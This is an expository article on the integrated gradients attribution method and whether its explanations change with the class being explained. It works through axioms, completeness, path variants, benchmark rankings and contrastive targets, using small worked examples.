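# Integrated gradients and its sensitivity to the class being explained

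## Explaining one output of a network that has many

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a neural network's output for a particular input. It assigns each input variable, such as the brightness of one pixel in a photograph, a number for how much that variable contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method and applied it to networks for images, text and molecules. The method is defined for a network that returns one number. Many networks return many numbers, and the method then gives a separate explanation for each. If two outputs depend on different parts of the input, their explanations should point to different parts, but it is surprisingly hard to establish whether they do and how strongly.

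### Networks with several outputs

The standard case is a classifier for photographs. The one in TensorFlow's tutorial on integrated gradients returns 1,001 numbers per photograph, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. These numbers are logits: raw scores, which may be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns all the logits together into probabilities that sum to one,

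$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. For a photograph of a fireboat, TensorFlow lists 32.6 per cent for "fireboat", 12.7 for "pier" and 5.7 for "suspension bridge", which leaves nearly half of the probability to the other 998 classes. Since the classes share one total, a change in any logit moves every probability, so it makes a difference whether one explains a logit or a probability.

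Other networks make a separate yes/no prediction for each label, so several labels can be likely at once. *RISE* (2018), a paper on a different explanation method, includes a photograph that scores 100 per cent for "bird" and 39 per cent for "person". These scores can't be shares of one total because they add up to more than 100 per cent. Language models have many more outputs, usually tens of thousands, because they give a score to every word or word fragment that might come next in a text.

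### Attributions and the choice of a target

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution for a function $F$ that takes $n$ input variables and returns a single number. The definition requires an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, which is an input that represents the absence of features. For photographs, they use a black image as the baseline. They include a baseline because people who blame an event on a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The attribution is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to the baseline.

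An invented network with only three pixels makes this concrete. Suppose the first pixel is bright when the picture contains a dog's snout, the second when it contains a cat's whiskers, and the third when it contains fur. The network has two logits:

$$\text{dog} = 3x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3, \qquad \text{cat} = -x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3.$$

With all three pixels at 1 and the baseline at 0, both logits equal 4. For linear functions like these, the natural attribution for each pixel is its coefficient times its change from the baseline. Integrated gradients gives exactly these values, $(3, -1, 2)$ for the dog logit and $(-1, 3, 2)$ for the cat logit. A negative value marks evidence against the class. The fur pixel correctly gets the same attribution for both logits because it has the same coefficient in each.

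Each output's coefficients are also its gradient, the rates at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Raising the snout pixel by 0.1 raises the dog logit by 0.3. In a real network the gradient varies from one input to the next, so integrated gradients adds it up along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input variables, because each pixel has three colour values. A list of that many attributions is too long to read, so researchers combine the three attributions at each pixel and display the results as a picture, called an attribution map or, in many papers, a saliency map. They look for features in the map. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" to mean a group of pixels together with their specific values. The patch that shows the dog's left ear is a feature in this sense, and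 the same patch painted green would be a different feature.

The class enters the definition of an attribution only through the function $F$. For a network $M$ with several outputs, Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, a documentation page for the explanation library Alibi, sets $F(x) = M_k(x)$, the $k$-th number that the network returns, and the user has to supply $k$. Software libraries call this setting the target. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the equivalent page for a library that works with PyTorch, has an example in which two small colour images go through a ten-class network with `target=3`. The call returns an attribution for class 3 for every colour value of every pixel. Attributions for class 5 require another run. A network with a single output needs no target, and a network whose output has further dimensions (a score for each class at each position in the image, say) needs a tuple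 of indices instead of a single index. DEEL's *API* page, for the library Xplique, writes the function being explained as `model(input)[target]`.

For classifiers, Seldon suggests explaining either the true class or the predicted class. That is often all a user wants. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) describes a network that gives "fireboat" a probability very close to 1 on one photograph, which leaves little reason to ask about a second class. But if a network gives 32.6 per cent to "fireboat" and 12.7 per cent to "pier", a user might reasonably ask where the score for "pier" came from.

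### A dog and a cat in one photograph

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. The network has one output for "boxer", a breed of dog, and another for "tiger cat". One would expect the maps for these two outputs to differ, since the dog's face is presumably evidence for "boxer" and the cat's stripes for "tiger cat".

Selvaraju and colleagues say that a good visual explanation should be "class-discriminative", meaning that it locates the target category in the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient with an altered rule for the backward pass, does badly by this standard because its maps for the cat and dog classes are nearly identical. Their own method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network and produces a much coarser map, but the map covers only the cat for the cat output and only the dog for the dog output.

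The paper's figure also includes occlusion maps, which record how the score changes when one covers the image patch by patch. These closely resemble the Grad-CAM maps. This is at least some evidence against the possibility that the network uses both animals for both outputs, in which case guided backpropagation would be right and Grad-CAM would separate the animals too cleanly. The comparison is by eye and covers only one photograph, but it is the right sort of evidence because it comes from the network's behaviour and not from what a person recognises in the picture.

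Khakzar and colleagues call an explanation method class-sensitive if its explanations of two outputs differ whenever the input features that contribute to those outputs differ. The definition does not require different explanations when two outputs depend on the same features, and in that case different explanations would be wrong.

Exactly identical maps are correct if, for example, the cat logit always equals the dog logit minus 3. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so every attribution is the same. Trained networks are unlikely to have logits related so exactly, but heavily overlapping maps can still be correct. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates the question "Why husky?" from the question "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and counts integrated gradients among the methods that answer the first. Much of what raises the husky score, such as the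 general look of a dog, plausibly raises the shih-tzu score too, so the maps for the two breeds may look much alike without any fault in the method. Features that distinguish the breeds, such as fur texture, belong to the second question. In the three-pixel network, subtracting the cat's attributions from the dog's leaves $(4, -4, 0)$, with 0 for the fur pixel, which both animals share.

This makes similar maps on an ordinary photograph hard to interpret. As Khakzar and colleagues point out, a network may not use different features for different classes of natural image, so perhaps both pet outputs respond to the sofa. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by choosing the classes carefully. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, compare the highest-scoring class with the lowest-scoring one, and expect the lowest-scoring class's map to be uninformative because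 that class is not in the picture. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) defends the same choice because two such classes seldom depend on similar evidence. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compare the two highest-scoring classes instead. This is closer to what a user would ask, but it will more often pair similar classes such as terrier and poodle, for which they expect a smaller difference. Khakzar and colleagues generate the features artificially instead of using natural photographs, so that they control which output each feature affects.

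A difference between the maps of two classes also doesn't show that a method explains both classes. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) describes an example with deep Taylor decomposition, an older attribution method. For some images, the maps of two classes are practically the same. For others, one class has a negative logit and its map is all zeros. The two maps then differ greatly, but the map of zeros gives no information about its class.

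### The Sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar term, Sensitivity, for a different requirement, which concerns a single output. If the input and the baseline differ in one variable and that output differs between them, the variable must receive a non-zero attribution. They prove that integrated gradients satisfies this axiom.

The proof does not show whether the method is class-sensitive. A crude method that ignores the network and gives each pixel the difference between its value and its baseline value also satisfies the axiom, because if only one pixel differs from the baseline, that pixel gets a non-zero number. Yet in the three-pixel network this crude method returns $(1, 1, 1)$ for the dog, the cat, and any other class that might be added. The plain gradient generally changes with the selected output, but it violates the axiom wherever an output has levelled off,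 since the gradient there is zero even if the output is far above its value at the baseline.

*EvalAttAI* (2023) also uses the word "sensitivity", but to mean how much a method's map changes under small perturbations of the input. A low value means the maps are stable under noise, which is usually desirable. This kind of sensitivity does not measure whether the map changes with the class.

### What a map that ignores the class leaves out

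*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, the first for "Siberian husky" and the second for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Any reason a reader finds in the husky map for the first label therefore supports the second equally well. Rudin grants that such a map may still show which parts of the picture the network ignores, but it cannot explain why the network chose "husky". Nor can it help an engineer find out what made the network favour the wrong class over the right one in a misclassified photograph.

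Rudin's attention maps were not produced with integrated gradients, and one photograph cannot establish how common the failure is. She expects it to be common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and the edges in a photograph are the same whichever class is being explained.

The failure is also easy to miss. Rudin complains that papers tend to show only the map for the correct class, which would hide identical maps for all the other classes. Sundararajan and colleagues compute the gradients for their photographs only for the highest-scoring class, so those examples do not show whether the maps differ between classes. Their translation example is more informative because they explain each piece of the German output separately, and the attributions change from piece to piece, with "und" depending mostly on "and" and "morgen" mostly on "morning". But these outputs occupy successive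 positions in a sentence, whereas "boxer" and "tiger cat" are rival labels for the same photograph. A closer comparison would be to explain "Morgen" and "Abend" as candidates for the same position.

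## How integrated gradients computes an attribution

Integrated gradients repairs the fault of the plain gradient noted above, that it is zero wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the fault on a network with one input and one ReLU. A ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that returns its input if the input is positive and returns 0 otherwise. The network computes

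$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger $x$. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, and only $x$ can have caused the increase. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and an explanation based on that gradient would attribute none of the increase to $x$.

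The scores of large image classifiers flatten in the same way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, dimmed thirty random ImageNet photographs by multiplying every pixel by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 (a black image) and 1 (the original). They ran the dimmed copies through GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier, and recorded the score of each photograph's top class. The score levelled off for every photograph as $\alpha$ increased, in most cases at around $\alpha = 0.2$, when the picture is still very dark. The logits level off too, so the softmax isn't the only cause.

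One photograph shows a reflex camera, to which the network gives a score of 99.4 per cent. Most of the pixels with large gradients lie to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network uses those regions, the researchers blacked them out. The score rose slightly, to 99.7 per cent, which suggests that the large gradients were marking the wrong pixels. In darker copies of the photograph, where the score still rises with brightness, the large gradients lie on the camera itself.

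### The calculation

Adding up the gradient along the whole path avoids the problem, because the path includes the stretch on which the output is still rising. For a target output $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of variable $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of the gradient along that line, so the attribution is an average slope multiplied by the distance that the variable has travelled. A program approximates it in four steps:

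1. Interpolate between the baseline and the input to get a series of evenly spaced points. If the baseline is black, these are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.
2. Run each copy through the network and compute the gradient of the target output with respect to every input variable.
3. Average the gradients over the copies, separately for each variable.
4. Multiply each average by the variable's value in the input minus its value in the baseline.

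In the one-variable example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

The 2016 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient by removing pixels from 150 photographs. The researchers removed the 5,000 most important pixels according to each method, about a tenth of the image, in batches of 100, and averaged the drop in the top class's score. Removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients caused the larger drop. The researchers warn that images with missing pixels look unnatural, and a score may fall simply because the network was not trained on images like them. The test also covers only the top class, as do the photograph examples in their 2017 paper.

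### Why the attributions add up

The attribution in the one-variable example equals the rise in the output because integrated gradients satisfies completeness: the attributions of all variables sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. The proof takes a few lines. Let

$$g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big),$$

the output at position $\alpha$ on the line, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule,

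$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right side becomes the sum of the attributions. Each small step along the line changes the output a little, the chain rule splits that change among the variables, and the method adds up each variable's share over all the steps.

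The completeness proof needs conditions on $F$ because a function with ReLUs has kinks where the gradient does not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assume that $F$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these assumptions are too weak even for a function of one variable. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Common networks meet this condition.

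Integrated gradients also requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the path, and this can fail. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink wherever $x_1 = x_2$, which includes every point on the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the attributions then do not exist. Software will still return numbers in such a case, but they depend on its convention for handling ties.

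### How many steps

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With five steps, the one-variable example uses the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two of these gradients are 1 and three are 0, so the estimate is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$ instead of 1. With 51 steps, the estimate is 0.98.

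Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5 per cent. They use 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation network, which is highly nonlinear. The measurements on GoogLeNet suggest why 20 steps may be too few for some photographs. If most of the rise in the score happens before $\alpha = 0.2$, only four of the 20 gradients come from that part of the path.

Completeness provides a way to check whether $m$ is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to add up the attributions, compare the total with the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline, and increase $m$ if the two disagree. Each output has its own scores, so developers have to repeat the check for every class.

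The check covers only the total, so an error in one pixel can cancel an error in another. A method that assigned the entire difference to the top left pixel of every photograph would pass for every class, while always producing the same useless map. A good total means that the numerical integration is probably accurate enough, but it is not evidence that the attribution is assigned to the right pixels.

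### Dividing credit between variables

When a function has several variables, there is often more than one sensible way to divide the change in its output among them. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path, the point at position $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so $x_1$ is the smaller variable and the output equals $x_1$. The gradient is therefore $(1, 0)$ along the path, and integrated gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$.

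The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from economics, changes the variables one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, in every possible order, and averages the resulting attributions. If $x_1$ changes first, the minimum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes, so the method attributes the rise to $x_2$. The opposite order attributes it to $x_1$, so each variable's average attribution is $1/2$.

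Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective." One argument for integrated gradients is that $x_1$ limits the output here, since a small change in $x_2$ would make no difference. An argument for Shapley-Shubik is that the output would be 0 without $x_2$. Either way, a zero attribution from integrated gradients does not mean that removing the variable would leave the output unchanged.

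The minimum also shows that a small change in the input can move all the credit from one variable to the other. Integrated gradients still gives all the credit to $x_1$ at $(1, 1.01)$, but gives it all to $x_2$ at $(1, 0.99)$, where $x_2$ is the smaller variable. Shapley-Shubik gives each variable about half in both cases. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves more generally that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLUs or maximums, so the change in the attributions may exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the input. If the gradient changes smoothly enough, the paper can bound the change in the attributions by such a multiple.

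There are strong practical reasons not to use Shapley-Shubik, at least for images. With $n$ variables there are $n!$ orders, and even a single order takes $n$ runs of the network, or 10,000 for a 100 by 100 image with one variable per pixel. The method also runs the network on images that take some pixels from the input and the rest from the baseline, which may look nothing like its training data.

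### Other paths, other attributions

The proof of completeness works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, not just a straight line, if one multiplies the gradient at each point by the direction of travel there. Sundararajan and colleagues call the resulting attribution methods path methods. They all distribute the same total but generally divide it differently.

Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with $F = x_1 x_2$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so on a plot of the unit square with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the attribution of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas always add up to 1, the rise in the output. The straight diagonal splits the square in half and gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. A path that goes right and then up gives $(0, 1)$, and one that goes up and then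 right gives $(1, 0)$.

When the output depends on combinations of pixels in a photograph, the credit a pixel gets depends on the path from the baseline to the photograph, as well as on the network and the baseline. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, as in the three-pixel network with dog and cat logits, the gradient is the same everywhere, so every path gives a pixel the same credit.

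### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues try to justify the straight line by listing properties that an attribution method should have. They say they chose this approach because none of the experimental tests they could think of distinguished between flaws in the network, flaws in the attribution method, and artefacts from altering the data.

**Implementation invariance.** Two networks that return the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however different they are inside. Consider

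$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The inner parts of the two networks differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both networks return 0. For the input $(3, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, both outputs equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$ at position $\alpha$ on the straight path. The gradient is therefore zero until $\alpha = 0.5$ and $(1, -1)$ after that. The attributions are $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ for $x_1$ and $-0.5$ for $x_2$, which sum to the output of 1. Integrated gradients gives this result for both networks because it uses only the gradients of the overall function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score backward through the layers using their own rules, give different attributions for the two networks.

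The first of these networks also shows what is wrong with guided backpropagation, whose maps for the dog and the cat were nearly identical. Raising $x_2$ lowers the output, but guided backpropagation gives $x_2$ an attribution of zero because it discards negative signals when it passes backward through a ReLU.

**Sensitivity(b)**, also called dummy, requires that a variable get an attribution of zero if the output does not depend on it. Integrated gradients satisfies this because the gradient with respect to such a variable is zero everywhere. The requirement applies to a pixel only if no change to that pixel could affect the output for any image, and few pixels in a trained classifier are likely to meet that condition.

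Integrated gradients is linear, so if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. This holds because gradients and integrals are linear, and it determines how the attributions for different outputs of one network relate to each other.

**Symmetry** requires that two variables get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, if a network computes the sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$, and both variables are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, they should get equal attributions.

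The list also includes the Sensitivity axiom from the previous section (now "Sensitivity(a)"). Sundararajan and colleagues derive it from completeness, arguing that if only one variable differs from the baseline, it must account for the whole difference in the output. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness alone doesn't guarantee this, because a method could satisfy it and still attribute part of the difference to an unchanged variable. The argument works for integrated gradients because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives every unchanged variable an attribution of zero, which leaves the whole difference to the changed one.

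### Is integrated gradients the only method that satisfies them?

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They make an exception for averages over several paths, such as Shapley-Shubik, which also satisfy the axioms. Later work found that both uniqueness claims are wrong as stated.

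"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" bases its claim that only path methods always satisfy four axioms on a theorem Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about cost sharing, the problem of dividing a project's cost among its participants. In that setting, the cost never falls when a participant demands more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output, however, can fall when an input increases, and attributions are often negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this difference invalidates the argument. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which each variable moves from its baseline value to its input value without reversing direction. Once negative attributions are allowed, methods that use non-monotone paths also satisfy the four axioms.

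A path that loops around the square shows the problem. Suppose $F = x_1 x_2$ again, and the path goes right along the bottom of the square, up the right side, left along the top and down to the start, then right and up to $(1,1)$. The attributions are $-1$ for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They sum to 1, as completeness requires, but a negative attribution for $x_1$ is absurd because raising $x_1$ never lowers the output anywhere in the square. No monotone path or average of monotone paths could produce this result.

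The claim might still hold if "path methods" includes paths that double back, since the loop is still a path. Lundstrom and colleagues leave this question open. They repair the original claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if moving variables from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The result extends to networks with ReLUs if the paths do not run along the kinks.

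The symmetry claim fails because the axiom applies only to variables whose input values are equal and whose baseline values are equal. A path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example in which each variable follows

$$x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. For $F = x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1, 0.5)$, this path gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, where the straight line gives 0.25 to each. It violates no axiom on the original list. Lerma and Lucas, who found the first counterexample of this kind, admit that theirs is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it.

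Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness in four ways. The most natural one adds affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when an input's units change. For example, rewriting a network to take a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit should not change the attributions. A path method can satisfy this only if all its paths are stretched copies of a single path, the one from all zeros to all ones. On that path every variable starts at 0 and ends at 1, so symmetry applies to every pair, and all the variables must move together along a straight diagonal. Stretching that diagonal produces only straight lines, so integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

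The other characterizations don't assume a path method. The distinctive axiom in one of them is proportionality, which requires each attribution to be proportional to the variable's value when the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero. This makes sense when the variables are dollars that several people have put into one fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning. Another characterization uses symmetric monotonicity, which compares attributions per unit of change. If, at every point between the baseline and the input, one function responds at least as strongly to its variable as a second function does to its own, the first variable's attribution per unit must be at least as large as the second's.

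The last characterization starts from products of powers of the inputs. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(2,2)$, integrated gradients attributes $100/101$ of the output to $x_1$ and $1/101$ to $x_2$, in proportion to their exponents. The Shapley value, the averaging method described earlier as Shapley-Shubik, attributes half to each. Integrated gradients is the only method that divides the output of every such product in proportion to the exponents and makes the attributions of a smooth function the limit of those of its polynomial approximations.

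These results make the choice of the straight line much less arbitrary than the original argument did, but someone who prefers an equal split for $x_1^{100} x_2$ has no reason to accept the last of them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and they treat the more distinctive axioms as a guide to where integrated gradients is suitable. The axioms offer only modest help in comparing classes, because none of them sets a minimum for how much the maps of two classes must differ.

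### Variants that change the path

Researchers who change the path usually do so because the maps look grainy or because the method handles some kind of feature badly. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) tries to reduce the noise. As Lundstrom and colleagues describe it, the method is based on the idea that noise accumulates along the straight line, so it takes a different path. It chooses this path using the gradients along the way. The paper proves that symmetric variables still get equal attributions if they have equal values at every point of the path.

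An adaptive path complicates comparisons between classes, because two outputs of the same network have different gradients and so will generally get different paths. Some of the difference between their maps may therefore come from the change of path. Linearity is also no longer guaranteed, because the path for a sum of two functions may not match the path for either one.

In Blur IG, the photograph starts heavily blurred and gradually sharpens along the path instead of fading in from black. This avoids the information that an artificial baseline such as a black image can introduce.

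*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) addresses features that duplicate each other. Suppose the output depends only on the largest of several such features, so that any one of them would be enough. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then gives them all the same attribution, at least if the software shares the gradient equally at ties. If these attributions are high, the copies can fill the top of the ranking and push out features that carry different information. In each round, Greedy PIG computes integrated gradients, fixes the features with the highest attributions at their input values, and repeats this for the rest. Once one of the copies is fixed, the others add nothing and drop in the ranking. This suits someone who wants a short list of features that is enough for the prediction. Axiotis and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to credit every feature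 would rather have the duplicates share equally.

They also try a different target. They argue that the top class's score gives an incomplete picture when the network is uncertain, so they offer a version that searches for features that reproduce the probabilities of all the classes together. The resulting map is not specific to any one class.

It is unclear how much the variants improve on the original in general. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) compared eleven explanation methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, using 50 steps for standard integrated gradients and the path variants. The table gives the average rank of five of the eleven methods, where 1 is best and 11 is worst.

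| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 5.67 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Guided IG | 6.33 | 4.33 | 7.83 |
| Blur IG | 6.67 | 6.00 | 5.83 |
| IG-IDGI | 5.33 | 6.00 | 3.33 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.50 |

Guided IG beats the standard method on ViT-Base but does much worse on CLIP. IG-IDGI, which modifies the direction of integration, does the opposite. SmoothGrad improves integrated gradients most consistently. It keeps the straight line and averages the maps of several noisy copies of the photograph. But on BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad ranks below plain integrated gradients (8.33 against 6.33, where lower is better).

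Small differences in these ranks mean little. They average six columns of results, two of which are identical throughout, so one measure in effect counts twice. The individual measures also give conflicting results. On ResNet-50, Guided IG is the best of all eleven methods on the test that deletes the most important pixels and tracks the fall in the score, but it does worse than the standard method on the test that inserts those pixels and tracks the rise. None of the measures compares the maps of two classes, so a variant could rank first and still produce nearly the same map for "boxer" and "tiger cat".

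## What changes when another output is explained

When a user explains "tiger cat" instead of "boxer", only the gradient in the formula for integrated gradients changes. Both runs use the same interpolated photographs and multiply the averaged gradient by the same factor, $(x_i - x'_i)$. This shared factor can make the two maps look similar even when their gradients differ.

### How the shared factor makes maps look alike

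With a black baseline, the factor is the pixel's brightness. A black pixel gets an attribution of zero for every class, and a bright pixel tends to get a large one for every class, though its sign may differ between classes.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the average gradient at each pixel is either 1 or −1, and that the values for one class are unrelated to those for the other. The two maps then have the same sign at about half the pixels, as expected by chance. But if a researcher drops the signs before displaying the maps, every value is just the brightness of its pixel, so both maps become identical copies of the photograph.

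Real gradients also vary in size, so real maps keep some difference when the signs are removed, though it may be hard to see. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang compare explanations of different targets and report that, for methods that trace an output back to the pixels, the input image dominates the map and makes the differences almost invisible. They rely on numerical tests for these methods and put the pictures in an appendix. The averaged gradients could be displayed without the factor, but they would no longer add up to the change in the output.

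### A network with two classes and three variables

The shared factor isn't the only reason for similar maps. Consider a network with the logits

$$A = 3x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3, \qquad B = x_1 + 3x_2 + 5x_3,$$

a baseline of zero and the input $(1, 1, 1)$. All three factors are 1, so they have no effect here. The table gives the attributions for four possible targets.

| Target | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
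|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit $A$ | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Logit $B$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| $A - B$ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax probability of $A$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The logit attributions are the coefficients. The target $A - B$ equals $2x_1 - 2x_2$, so $x_3$ drops out. A target defined as a difference between classes is called a contrastive target.

The probability takes one more step. With two classes, the softmax probability of $A$ is

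$$p_A = \frac{e^A}{e^A + e^B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A-B)}},$$

which depends only on $A - B$. On the straight path the three variables are always equal, so $A - B$ stays at 0 and $p_A$ stays at 0.5. The slope of $p_A$ with respect to $A - B$ is $p_A(1 - p_A) = 0.25$, and multiplying $(2, -2, 0)$ by 0.25 gives $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$. The attributions sum to zero because the probability is the same at both ends of the path, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ still get credit because they push in opposite directions.

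All four rows are correct. The feature $x_3$ is the strongest in both logit maps because it contributes most to both raw scores, but it has no effect on the difference between them. Its top rank in both maps therefore doesn't mean that integrated gradients ignores the class.

### The attribution of a difference

That the third row of the table equals the first minus the second is no accident. The gradient of $A - B$ is the gradient of $A$ minus the gradient of $B$, and since the path and the factor are the same for both, the subtraction carries through the integral. With the target written as a superscript,

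$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{A-B}(x) = \mathrm{IG}_i^{A}(x) - \mathrm{IG}_i^{B}(x).$$

By the axiom of linearity, the contrastive map for two classes is the difference between their logit maps, so it contains no information beyond those two maps. For TensorFlow's network with 1,001 classes, 1,001 runs, one per class, are enough to obtain the contrastive map of any of the 500,500 pairs.

The subtraction has to use the raw attributions. For the dog and cat logits in the first section, the difference is $(4, -4, 0)$, but taking absolute values first gives $(2, -2, 0)$, which halves the contrast. Scaling each map to its own maximum is also a mistake, because if the maxima differ, a feature that contributes equally to both logits no longer cancels.

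Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply integrated gradients to the difference between two ImageNet class logits of a ResNet-50 network, and divide the credit among ten "concepts" instead of pixels. The concepts are recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from a late layer of the network. For "beagle" against "English foxhound", two breeds that the network often confuses, several important concepts raise both logits strongly and partly cancel in the difference. One concept that ranks high for "beagle" alone matters much less to the choice between the breeds. Another beagle concept favours the foxhound. Against "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses with "beagle" less often, more of the concepts clearly favour the beagle.

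Visser and colleagues test the rankings by removing concepts from the layer and measuring how much the difference between the logits changes. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed this difference more than removing random ones. The advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class. These results support using contrastive targets to separate shared evidence from distinguishing evidence. They are weaker evidence about integrated gradients on pixels, because a standard ResNet has little more than one linear step between its last features and its logits, so the calculation is almost as simple as the one in the table.

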